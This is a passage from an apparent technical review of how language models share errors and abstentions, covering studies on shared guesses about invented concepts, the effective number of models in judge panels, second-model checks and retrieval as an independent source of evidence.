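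Their hiring simulation is more informative because it counts joint rejections. In it, 20 firms each ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants independently. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably poor candidates, so part of this agreement may have been correct. Still, having 19 other firms to apply to helped a rejected applicant much less than it would have if the rankings were independent.

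### Shared guesses about invented concepts

All these studies leave open whether models agree because they learned the same things. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed this possibility by asking about things that do not exist. They had 13 models from four developers write hard multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts and mark one option as correct. One example is a question about which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction", which is not a real physics term. Each model then answered questions written by all 13, with the options shuffled.

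The models could not have learned the answers, so they should have matched the marked option 25% of the time. When they answered, they matched it 54% of the time. In a second version, the question writer composed a textbook paragraph about its invented concept and then based a question on it. The answering models never saw the paragraph, but they matched the marked option 86% of the time. If two models each match the same key on 86% of questions, they must agree on at least 72%.

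Clues in the questions are part of the explanation. In the second version, the marked option was often the longest. When the researchers tried to guess the answers to 340 of the questions, they were right on 35% of the first version and 55% of the second. The models did much better, and no single clue the researchers examined could account for the difference. Zhou and colleagues report similar results in a 2025 revision after letting the models answer freely, so the effect did not depend on having options to choose from.

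Shared web text alone does not seem to be enough. Older models, even GPT-NeoX with 20 billion parameters, also learned from large collections of web pages but failed to match the marked options. Small recent models such as Mistral 7B matched them before any post-training, so something in recent pretraining is probably responsible, perhaps the amount of text, its selection or the growing share written by other models.

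In the experiment, the models guessed the same answer even though they could not have learned anything about the question, because they rated similar answers as plausible. So when two models agree on an obscure fact, a user can't conclude that either of them learned it.

### Encyclopedias with few subjects in common

*LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) seems to show that models know very different things. The researchers had GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B write encyclopedias from memory. Each model began with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote articles on the names it had linked there, and so on. The researchers compared the first 120,000 subjects from each model. Only 20,417 appeared in all three encyclopedias, or 7.3% of the distinct subjects.

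Saeed and Razniewski interpret this as a real difference in knowledge. They cite earlier work in which different models differed much more from each other than repeated runs of the same model did, so random variation is unlikely to be the main cause. Even when they restricted the models to a single topic, such as ancient Babylon, any two models shared only about a fifth of their subjects.

But a model can know about a subject and never link to it. The comparison stopped at 120,000 articles, while GPT-5-mini eventually wrote about a million, so many of the subjects missing from its first 120,000 may have appeared later. A small difference in early links also leads the models to write about different subjects. If three models with identical knowledge each chose 120,000 subjects at random from the same list of 314,000, about 7.3% of the chosen subjects would appear in all three encyclopedias,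 so the 7.3% found in the comparison reveals little about how much the models' knowledge differs.

The overlap therefore reflects which subjects the models write about at least as much as it reflects their knowledge. The selection of subjects still gives some information. In samples of 1,000 subjects each, Wikipedia covered 94% of those in all three encyclopedias, but only 71% to 72% of those outside this shared core. This fits the evidence from document counts that models share well-documented facts and differ more on obscure ones. To find out whether the models' knowledge also differs, Saeed and Razniewski could ask each model about subjects that only the others had covered.

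### From shared errors to shared abstentions

To predict co-abstention from a forced-choice test, a researcher has to estimate whether the models would have declined to answer if they could. That depends on why both failed.

| Why both models lose the mark | If they must choose | If they may abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither learned the fact, and the options seem equally plausible | They often choose different wrong answers | Both abstain, if both are cautious |
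| Neither learned the fact, but one wrong option looks right | They choose the same wrong answer | Either may abstain or guess |
| Both learned the same false claim | They choose the same wrong answer | Both answer wrongly |
| The answer key is faulty | Both choose the true answer | Both choose the true answer |

Agreement on a wrong answer is thus a poor guide to whether models would abstain together, and may even be a sign that they wouldn't. When forced to guess, models often give different answers to the questions on which cautious models would most readily abstain together. Bradley's 160 questions probably include some of these, as well as some that elicit shared misconceptions. But we can't tell the two kinds apart by the level of agreement, because models also converge on guesses about invented concepts.

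How often both models fail is a better guide. The Colombian results suggest that many of the same questions are hard for current models, and Ashuach and colleagues found a similar pattern among smaller models. But the rates of joint failure and joint abstention can differ, because models also decline questions they could have answered. GPT-4o did so often in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, who asked the same questions with and without an option to abstain. Repeating that experiment with many models and publishing each response would show directly how many shared errors become shared abstentions.

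In *Shared Imagination*, several models declined to answer some questions despite instructions in the prompt to choose an answer. On the questions written without a paragraph, GPT-4 abstained on 25%, Llama 3 70B on 22% and Claude 3 Opus on 56%, while several other models never or almost never did. Models that made similar guesses differed widely in how often they abstained, so their shared guesses would not have predicted how often they abstained together.

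The models that did abstain also seem to have reacted to similar features. GPT-4 declined 43% of the questions written by Claude 3 Haiku but only 14% of those by Mixtral 8x7B. Llama 3 70B declined 38% and 10% of the same two sets. Across all 13 question writers, the correlation between the two models' abstention rates is 0.82. This correlation compares sets of 340 questions, so it doesn't show whether the models declined the same questions within each set. The differences between sets would by themselves raise the share of questions that both models declined only from the 5.4% expected by chance to about 5.9%.

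When the question writers worked from a paragraph, GPT-4's abstention rate fell from 25% to 3% and Claude 3 Opus's fell from 56% to 13%. Neither model could have known the answers in either version, so they must have abstained less because the questions seemed more convincing.

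## What a second model's answer or abstention adds

A user who gets "I don't know" from model A can put the same question to model B. If B also abstains, the user has to decide how much the second abstention adds to the first. If B answers, the user has to decide whether B learned the fact in training or is guessing. In both cases, the value of asking B depends on how closely its behaviour follows A's.

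### Two abstentions

Suppose a historian has a list of questions about minor poets and wants to know which are worth a trip to the archives. A fifth of them are unanswerable because no surviving record contains the answer. The rest are answerable but obscure. A model abstains on 90% of the unanswerable questions and 70% of the obscure ones.

Before asking any model, the historian should give each question a 0.20 probability of being unanswerable. After model A abstains, the probability is

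(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.24

Now suppose model B, which abstains at the same rates, abstains too. If its abstentions are independent of A's among the unanswerable questions and also among the obscure ones, the probability becomes

(0.2 × 0.9²) / (0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.7²) = 0.29

If B always does what A does, B's abstention adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.24. If their abstentions correlate at 0.5 within each kind of question, the probability rises to 0.26.

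Even fully independent abstentions would add little evidence here, because the models also abstain on most of the obscure questions. Each independent abstention multiplies the odds that the question is unanswerable by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, so the historian would need six to raise the probability above one half. A less cautious model would be more useful. If a model abstained on 90% of the unanswerable questions but only 30% of the obscure ones, a single abstention would raise the probability to 0.43, slightly higher than it would be after four independent abstentions from the original models.

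### When one model abstains and the other answers

If B answers after A has abstained, the figure that matters is B's accuracy on the questions that A declines.

In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, A declined 300 and B answered 150 of those. Suppose B is right on 80% of all the questions it answers, but on only 60 of these 150, or 40%, because A tends to decline questions that are hard for B too. A user who turns to B only after A abstains will then find that 40% of B's answers are right.

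Of the 300 questions, B would answer 60 correctly and 90 wrongly and leave 150 unanswered. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the user would do better to stop when A abstains. A user who can easily check a suggested name might still want B's answer, since confirming a name is often easier than finding one.

Overall test scores are a poor guide to how often one model is right on the questions another didn't fully answer. On the revised AA-Omniscience test, Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 68% of all the questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon didn't fully answer about 37% of them. Given only those two figures, Claude could have been right on anywhere from 13% to 100% of the questions Gemini didn't fully answer.

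### The effective number of models

A developer may combine the verdicts of many models instead of two. The effective number of models in the group is the number of independent models that would provide the same information as the group.

To derive it, score each model's response as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let v be the variance of this score, which we take to be the same for every model. If k models have an average correlation of r between their scores, the variance of their mean score is

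(v / k) × [1 + (k − 1) × r]

The 1 in the brackets comes from each model's own variance, and the other term comes from the correlation of each model with the k − 1 others. The mean of n independent models would have a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The effective number is k when r is 0 and falls to 1 when r is 1. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5, a thousand models would carry less information than two independent ones. The same formula works for abstentions. Models A and B, whose abstentions had a phi of 0.49, amount to about 1.3 independent models.

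*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (Hirsch, Raab and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to five locally run models that judged whether each of 63,529 Linux software packages was relevant to cryptography. If the models had voted independently, the number of "yes" votes per package would have had a variance of 0.378. The actual variance was 1.17, about 3.1 times as large. That ratio implies a correlation of 0.52 and reduces the five models to about 1.6 effective models (5 divided by 3.1). At that correlation, adding models could never raise the effective number above about two.

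This correlation is between the models' votes, which includes agreement on right answers. The 1.6 therefore doesn't measure how much their mistakes overlapped.

The researchers also labelled 390 packages by hand and compared F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged packages that are relevant with the share of relevant packages that the models flag. At first, the majority vote scored 72% and the best single model 77%. After they tailored the prompts to each model, the vote scored 86% and the best model 84%. They had used the same 390 packages to adjust the prompts, so the vote's small advantage might not hold for new packages.

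### Panels of judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation between models' errors directly. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and a model counted as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human label. Over 1,000 pairs, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent models. The first five models accounted for nearly all of that figure. It was 2.35 and 2.48 on two other datasets, while the corresponding figures for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8.

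The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the first dataset, and the best single model on 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best model beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. A user without the human labels might not know which model was best, so the panel could still be the safer choice. But all nine models gave the same label to 319 pairs in the first dataset, and 29 of those labels were wrong.

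Kohli estimated that independent models with the same error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The actual vote fell 22 points short, and differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of that gap. However, Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about a pair, which may not match what models find hard. A third of the sample also came from the pairs that people disagreed about most, so some of the models' shared errors may have been reasonable readings that most annotators did not choose.

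Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had five open models choose the better of two responses to a prompt. They asked each model in two ways, which gave them ten judges. On 1,133 pairs of responses, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, which made the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs. These three were right 92% of the time on average, compared with 66% for the five open models when asked in the same way. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three amounted to about 1.4 independent judges. Goel and colleagues also found that stronger models make more similar errors. Whether the models shared a developer made little difference. Across six frontier models, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40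 between Google's three Gemini models.

Combining those six frontier models with the five open ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made largely different mistakes. The mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, while GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3% with an effective number of only 1.4. The open models made the panel more independent partly by adding new mistakes. Independence alone doesn't make a model worth adding, since random guesses would also be independent.

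The effective number is more useful for judging how certain a result is. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but those votes are not independent. When Hossain and colleagues repeatedly compared two systems on one category of questions, 28% of the comparisons were statistically significant only if they treated every vote as independent. In mathematics, the figure was at most 2%. A researcher who counted ten models' abstentions on 100 questions as 1,000 independent observations could make the same mistake.

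### Where a different model helps

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) found a clear benefit from combining models, especially in mathematics. It compared the most common answer among 12 solutions by Qwen3-235B with the majority answer of a panel of four models from different developers, including Qwen, that each solved the problem once. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen's most common answer was right on 11 and the panel's answer on 17. No method of choosing among Qwen's 12 solutions could have got more than 17 right. On 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, the panel gained only 2.6 points, which could be due to chance.

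Repeated attempts by one model had an error correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.47 for models from different families. Four responses therefore count as about 1.3 effective models in the first case and 1.7 in the second. That difference seems too small to explain such a large gain, but the effective number doesn't measure whether models that fail give the same wrong answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so models that fail can easily give different wrong answers, and two correct models can then outvote two that fail.

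Liu gives a formula for the rate at which every model on a panel gives the same wrong answer. For two models, it reduces to

rate of shared wrong answers = s² × [(1 − a)² + r × a × (1 − a)]

Here a is the models' accuracy, r is the correlation between their errors, and s is the probability that a model that fails gives the most tempting wrong answer. If a is 0.6 and r is 0.47, both models fail on about 27% of problems. They give the same wrong answer on 0.3% of problems if s is 0.1, and on 17% if s is 0.8. For the panel of four, the observed rate of identical wrong answers was zero on AIME, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro.

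*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) studied a different task, finding errors in a text. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts (code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean) and planted five errors in each. Two reviews of the same text by Claude in separate sessions shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while a review by Claude and one by a different model shared 37% to 46%. These figures are Jaccard indices, which also depend on how many errors each reviewer finds, so different blind spots may not fully explain the lower overlap.

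In one comparison, Claude found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Together they found 85 (56.7%), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%). GPT-5.4 found 43% of all the errors but only 31% of those Claude had missed (29 of 94), so the errors Claude missed were also harder for GPT-5.4 to find.

It isn't clear whether the second model helped because it was different. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 pieces with complete data, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and one review by each model found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison also used one of Claude's better rounds of reviews, and Song could not check Claude's records against its raw output.

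*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) provides further evidence that asking one model repeatedly is a weak check. Fifty-three graduate students sampled each of three GPT-4.1 models 50 times per question, collecting 265,000 answers. The correlation between how consistent a model's answers were and whether its most common answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across the tests. On GPQA, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of its results, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

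These figures concern agreement within a model. A smaller test compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with the 27% to 38% expected by chance. Each comparison involved only 12 to 15 questions, and the answer key may have been wrong on a few. Still, Ding's results on GPQA are consistent with Liu's. A second model family is a weaker check on four-option science questions than on mathematics problems with a thousand possible answers.

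### Using other models to decide when to abstain

A second model can also help decide whether the first should answer. *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) introduces two methods for this and tests them with Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT. In Cooperate, other models comment on a proposed answer, and a judge model uses the comments to accept or reject the answer. In Compete, other models propose different answers and write a passage supporting each. The original model answers again after reading each passage, and it abstains if its answer changes in most cases.

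Compete can expose a gap that all the models share, because it tests whether the original model changes its answer when challenged and doesn't require the other models to have the correct one. The researchers tested it on questions about elections in 2023, which they expected the models to decline because the events came after their training data. On these and on deliberately ambiguous questions, Compete abstained more often on average than any other method. But a model may also abandon a correct answer after reading a persuasive false passage.

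The researchers compared their two methods with 11 others on four sets of questions. One of the two had the highest accuracy on answered questions in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. Abstaining more often tends to raise that accuracy. On MMLU, ChatGPT with Compete was right on 94.7% of the questions it answered, but it answered only about 34% of them, judging from the published scores. It made the right choice between answering and abstaining 60.2% of the time, counting an abstention as right if its answer would have been wrong. A simpler method, which asked ChatGPT several times and abstained if its answers varied too much, made the right choice 74.3% of the time.

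The original model can also write the comments itself. In one version of Cooperate, ChatGPT did this in the role of experts on several subjects. On three of the four question sets, its accuracy on the questions it answered was higher with these comments than with comments from Mistral and LLaMA. Those two were weaker models, so comments from a stronger model might have worked better.

Feng and colleagues also used abstention to decide when to fetch a document. Mistral-7B first answered without one, using Compete to decide whether to abstain. If it abstained, the system retrieved a document and repeated the process. A second abstention was a sign that the document had not helped. This reduced wrong answers by 21.2% to 56.6%. Giving Mistral a document for every MMLU question had lowered its accuracy on the questions it answered from 73.5% to 72.0%. The gain therefore probably came from retrieving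 selectively and abstaining when the document didn't help.

Later methods have used other models in simpler ways. Xiao and colleagues trained a shared predictor on several models' records of right and wrong answers. Liu's panel can abstain unless all four members agree, so no model has to judge another's work. Under this rule, the panel answered 85% of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, and 99.5% of its answers were right.

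On GPQA, answers given under the same rule were right only 76.9% of the time. The published rates imply that the panel agreed on about 26 of the 198 questions, and that six of the shared answers were wrong. On MMLU-Pro, the panel answered about 48% of the questions under the rule and got 70.2% of those right. Without the rule, its accuracy was only 37% on GPQA and 46% on MMLU-Pro. That is surprisingly low for such strong models, so a problem with the test set-up may have affected these figures.

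A rule based on agreement fails when all the models answer a question they should decline. Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, had GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 read 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring sessions. The models had to say why a student had gone wrong, or withhold a diagnosis if the excerpt contained too little evidence. Human annotators withheld a diagnosis on 21% of the excerpts, while each model did so on 9% or 10%. In one case, the transcript became unclear before the student finished, but all three models diagnosed a misunderstanding of the underlying mathematics.

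The models agreed with each other (kappas of 0.755 to 0.781) more than with the annotators (0.524 to 0.597). Their majority verdict agreed with the annotators no better than the best single model did. The sample is small, and the two annotators initially had a kappa of only 0.588 with each other, so their final labels are an imperfect standard. The information was also missing from the excerpt, not from the models' training data. Even so, the study shows how a second model can fail to catch the first model's overconfidence.

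### Why obscure facts are a hard case

A second model helps most when it can work out the answer from the question, as in mathematics, or when it is given the evidence, as in code review. A model can't work out where a minor poet was born, so if its training text didn't contain the birthplace, more reasoning may help it recognise that it doesn't know but won't give it the answer.

Voting also works poorly when few models know the answer. Suppose each of four models has a 20% chance of recalling an obscure fact. If they are independent, at least one recalls it 59% of the time. If their failures have the correlation of 0.47 that Liu measured, that chance falls to about 37% under Liu's model of how errors cluster. When only one model recalls the fact, its answer gets one vote, and so does each different guess. A rule that requires agreement then discards the right answer, while a simple vote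 leaves it tied with the guesses.

Asking several models can still show that some of them are guessing, as when the three chatbots gave different titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem may also differ, but abstentions look the same whether the models share a gap in knowledge or one of them was too cautious.

Combining strong and weak models is unlikely to help much with obscure facts, although it made the panel of judges more independent. Small models learn few rare facts, so a small model may make different mistakes from a large one without having learned anything the large one missed. A better choice would be a model trained on sources that the first model's developer left out, such as the German academic pages discussed earlier. A developer could measure the second model's accuracy in each subject on questions the first model abstained from, then send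 it only the questions it is likely to answer correctly.

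## How retrieval finds evidence outside the models

When a user asks for facts that a model lacks, retrieval can supply them if the search finds a page that states them. The developer does not have to train another model on different text to provide them.

### From a question to a handful of passages

A search has four steps: form a query, look it up in an index, rank the results and pass the best ones on. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that shows each step in detail.

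The query may be the user's own words, or a model may write it. For the question about the 2010 Rosenblatt Award, a model might search for "IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award 2010 recipient".

An index is a data structure built in advance so that the system doesn't have to read every document for every query. A keyword index lists the passages that contain each word. BM25, a standard scoring method, gives more weight to rare words, so "Rosenblatt" counts for much more than "award". A dense index uses a small model to turn each passage into a list of numbers (768 in this system). Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so a dense index can find a passage that shares no words with the query.

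Pavlíček and colleagues combine the two. Each passage scores 1/(60 + r) on each list where it appears, where r is its position counting from zero, and the system adds the scores. A passage ranked first on one list and tenth on the other scores 1/60 + 1/69, or about 0.031, while one ranked first on one list and missing from the other scores about 0.017. The system keeps up to 40 candidates, and another small model then compares each with the query and reorders them. The model that gives the verdict receives at most eight passages, totaling no more than 16,000 characters.

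A search engine returns a short preview of each page, and a model may answer from the previews without opening any pages. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), the open models' answers about sport were out of date 20.2% of the time when the models relied on previews alone. When they cited a page they had opened, only 1 answer in 48 was out of date.

### Why an index keeps facts that weights lose

An index stores each passage separately, so if a single page gives a minor poet's birthplace, a search for the poet's name can still find that page after a million pages about other poets are added. Kandpal and colleagues found that a few mentions in the training text are often not enough for a model to recall a fact. Two models can therefore both fail to store a fact that was in the training text of each, and retrieving one page can supply it to both.

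In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) trained models on a set of text collections and then let them search the same collections. Searching improved the models' scores on SimpleQA, MMLU and a set of mathematics problems, although it mostly returned text they had already trained on. To match the MMLU gain without searching, the models would have needed an average of 4.9 times as much training computation. The figure was 2.9 for the largest model, so the advantage may shrink as models grow.

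The gain on obscure facts was much larger. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.5% of SimpleQA questions from memory. With passages from the same collections it answered 65.7%, and reordering the passages raised that to 74.0%. Most of this gain depended on Wikipedia being in the index.

Larger models also fail to recall facts that were probably in their training data. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 2,104 questions whose answers all appear in Wikipedia, which most developers are thought to train on. Without search, accuracy ranged from 15.8% for Grok 4 Fast to 76.4% for Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark includes only questions that were difficult for a group of open models, so these scores are lower than they would be on a random sample of Wikipedia facts.

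### What makes a document a better check

A checker is useful to the extent that its mistakes do not follow the first model's, once the truth is fixed. Suppose model A makes 100 claims, of which 60 are true. A checker accepts or rejects each one. If p is the share of A's claims that are true, a the share of the true ones that the checker accepts, and b the share of the false ones that it accepts, then

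probability that an accepted claim is true = p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

In this invented example, one checker is a second model with many of the same gaps as model A, and the other compares each claim with documents.

| Checker | True claims accepted (of 60) | False claims accepted (of 40) | Probability that an accepted claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model (a = 90%, b = 60%) | 54 | 24 | 0.69 |
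| Document-based checker (a = 80%, b = 15%) | 48 | 6 | 0.89 |

Before either check, each claim had a 0.60 chance of being true. The second model's approval raises that only to 0.69. The document-based checker's approval raises it much more, although this checker rejects twice as many true claims, perhaps because it can't find a page that supports them.

The important figure is b, the rate at which the checker accepts false claims that A actually made. If the checker's mistakes were independent of A's, it would accept A's false claims no more often than other false claims. Suppose the second model accepts only 20% of false claims unrelated to A. A developer who tested it on those would expect its approval to raise the probability to 0.87, almost as high as the document-based checker's. The actual probability is 0.69, because the second model accepts A's false claims more often. A developer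 should therefore test a checker on A's errors rather than on false statements from elsewhere.

A coin toss is independent of A but leaves the probability at 0.60, so independence alone isn't enough. Documents would also lose their advantage if the document-based checker accepted 53% of A's false claims instead of 15%, because its approval would then be no stronger evidence than the second model's.

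When A abstains, a search, like a second model, may succeed less often on the questions that A declines than it does overall.

### Measured gains on rare facts

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) built PopQA, a set of roughly 14,000 questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure. They gave models the Wikipedia paragraph that a search ranked first. A version of GPT-3 answered 34% of the questions correctly from memory and 41% with the paragraph. It got 17% right only with the paragraph and another 10% right only without it.

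The gains came mostly from questions about obscure subjects. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-3 alone answered 19% correctly, and a model with only 2.7 billion parameters did better when given a retrieved paragraph. For well-known subjects, the paragraph often made no difference or misled GPT-3. The researchers therefore had the system search only when a subject's popularity was below a threshold. Their best version answered 46.5% of all questions correctly, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike.

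Later models gain more from a search tool. With one, the 15 models that Cheng and colleagues tested scored between 60.0% and 83.8%, a much narrower range than without it.

| Model | Questions without search | Questions with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |

The two columns come from different sets of questions, so the difference between them doesn't measure the gain from search. But GPT-5 mini, which recalled very little, came within ten points of GPT-5 when both could search, so how much a model remembers seems to matter much less when it can look things up.

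Few studies report what happens to abstentions when models can search. *Retrieved but Not Read* found that search raised accuracy on claims by 27.0 to 42.1 points, depending on the model, but the calculation excluded abstentions. The closest evidence comes from *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), which tested five models on questions they couldn't answer from memory. Without search, the models were right on only 19% to 39% of the questions, largely because they often abstained. With search, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast reached 83% and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 59%, while Mistral Small and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained little or nothing.

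For the two best models, search therefore added correct answers on at least 44% of the questions. Many of these must have replaced abstentions, but some may have replaced wrong answers, and the accuracy figures don't separate the two. Some questions were impossible to answer, such as those about an unnamed article, so no model could reach 100% accuracy.

Search can also make a model answer when it should have abstained. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search raised accuracy on answerable questions by 24.0% on average but lowered the rate of correct abstention on unanswerable ones by 12.8%. Models often searched repeatedly for answers that did not exist.

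### When the index and the training data overlap

Many indexes contain the same web pages that models learn from. This reduces the benefit of searching, but not by much. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to three billion parameters on part of a web collection. The models then searched either their training text or text from the same collection that was not used in training, and the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answer. For models with at least 728 million parameters, searching the training text gave 72% to 92% of the gain from searching the unused text.

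Most of the benefit therefore came from giving the models access to text they had seen but not fully absorbed. This supports using retrieval for shared gaps, even when the index contains nothing new. Retrieval may help less with shared mistakes. If a popular page contains a false claim, two models may both learn it, and a search may then return the same page as evidence. Singh and colleagues did not measure how often retrieved text repeats a model's errors.

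A fact can also be missing from both the models and the retrieval index. Text collections tend to cover the same subjects thinly, and an index built from pages similar to the training data will too. Saeed and Razniewski had models write encyclopedias, and even Wikipedia covered a smaller share of the less common subjects in them than of the more common ones.

On PopQA, search tended to fail on the same questions as GPT-3's memory, but it also found some answers that GPT-3 could not recall. Figures from Mallen and colleagues imply that the top retrieved paragraph contained the answer to 63% of the questions GPT-3 could answer from memory and 31% of those it could not. This gives a rough phi coefficient of about 0.31 between the two kinds of failure. Liu found a correlation of 0.47 between the errors of models from different families, though on very different questions.

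Rarity may not explain all of this correlation. Some PopQA questions ask for a colour or a country, which GPT-3 could often guess and which might appear in a paragraph by chance. The system also passed along only one paragraph, so some of the missing answers were probably in lower-ranked paragraphs.

Dense search may also have trouble with rare names, because it depends on a trained model. Mallen and colleagues found that it gave better results than keyword search overall, but worse results for the least popular subjects. An unusual name is especially useful in a keyword search, even if no model has learned anything about its owner.

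### Who writes the query and which pages rank first

When a model writes the search query, gaps in its knowledge can affect the results. A model that knows Michio Sugeno worked on fuzzy systems can search for "fuzzy systems pioneer Rosenblatt Award", while one that doesn't might add "neural networks" and find pages about other people. Singh and colleagues found that queries written with the correct answer in mind retrieved better passages on tasks that depend on knowledge but made little difference on others. A model that doesn't know the answer can't write such queries, and two models with the same gap may well write similar poor ones. Literature searches found no measurement of how often two models' queries miss the same page. Searching for the user's exact words first is a simple precaution.

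Search engines may also send different models to the same popular sites. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and collected the pages they cited. Of the 7,675 sites cited, 25 received 23.8% of the citations, with Wikipedia receiving the most, at about 3.6% of the total. The engines may have favoured these sites because they were the most relevant, rather than because they were popular. Much of the evidence still came from less popular sites.

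Search products can also differ widely in the pages they find. *User First Intelligence* (2026) describes an audit by Grossman and colleagues of 11,500 queries to Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini. The average Jaccard index between their sources was below 0.2, even though Google runs all three. Two assistants with the same gap in knowledge might therefore find different evidence. But different pages often contain the same copied material, so different addresses don't guarantee independent evidence.

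### AI-written pages in search results

A website may publish a model-written article that includes a birthplace the model invented. If a search later returns this article, a document-based checker may accept the invented birthplace, and the documents are no longer independent of the models.

Such pages are already common. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran a detector on the 19,154 cited pages whose text they could extract, and it classed about 16% as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The true shares may be higher, because the detector missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text. If it missed the same proportion of AI-generated text in the cited pages, the overall share would be about 23%.

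Ranking may increase exposure to AI-written text. According to *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), Dai and colleagues found that dense search tended to rank AI-written passages above human ones with the same meaning. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated a web that fills up with AI-written pages. For each of 1,000 questions, they started with ten real pages and added 20 that GPT-5-nano had written by combining the real ones. The AI-written pages made up 67% of the collection but about 80% of the top ten results.

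Accuracy stayed between about 68% and 71% throughout. This isn't surprising, because the new pages restated what the real ones contained. But ten results that derive from the same few pages provide less evidence than ten independent sources, so a checker that counted them as ten sources would be overconfident.

In a second test, the added pages contained deliberate errors. When these pages made up 67% of the collection, they took up 19% of the top ten places in keyword search. When GPT-5-nano did the ranking instead, almost none reached the top ten. Even with keyword search, accuracy fell only from 68% to 66%, mainly because the model that wrote the answers rarely cited the false pages.

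This is more encouraging about deliberate falsehoods than about shared mistakes. GPT-5-nano could reject many of the altered pages because they conflicted with the real ones or with what it had learned in training. It would have more trouble rejecting an error it was inclined to make, especially about a poet whom no other page mentions. Literature searches found no measurement of how often AI-written pages repeat the errors of the models that later read them.

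### How much error arises at each stage

Pavlíček and colleagues traced evidence from the index to the verdict for 293 claims. About two thirds of the claims were written from Wikipedia, and the rest came from real-world fact-checks. A Qwen model with nine billion parameters classified each claim as true, false, having conflicting evidence, or having too little evidence.

The system checked every claim twice. The first time, it searched a tiny collection that contained only the evidence human annotators had used, so it was almost certain to find that evidence. The second time, it searched about 20 million Wikipedia passages or, for each real-world claim, a large archive of web pages. The table shows where the annotators' evidence was lost in cases that ended in an error. It covers the simplest method, a single search with the claim itself as the query, and leaves out Wikipedia claims for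 which the annotators had found too little evidence.

| What happened to the evidence | Errors with the tiny collection | Errors with the full collection |
|---|---|---|
| It was not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| The search did not find it | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it but did not pass it on | 2 | 3 |
| The system failed to give a valid reply | 4 | 2 |
| All of it reached the model, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
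| **Total** | **62** | **90** |

With the full collection, 65 of the 90 errors involved evidence that was missing or that the search did not find, though this may not have caused all 65. The 37 errors in the first row all concern real-world claims for which the archive lacked at least one page that the annotators had cited. The system was right on 23 of the 60 such claims (38%), but on only 13 of the 39 (33%) for which the archive had every cited page. Other pages could sometimes supply the same evidence, and having the right page in the archive helped little if the search didn't find it. The search delivered passages from every cited page for only six of those 39 claims.

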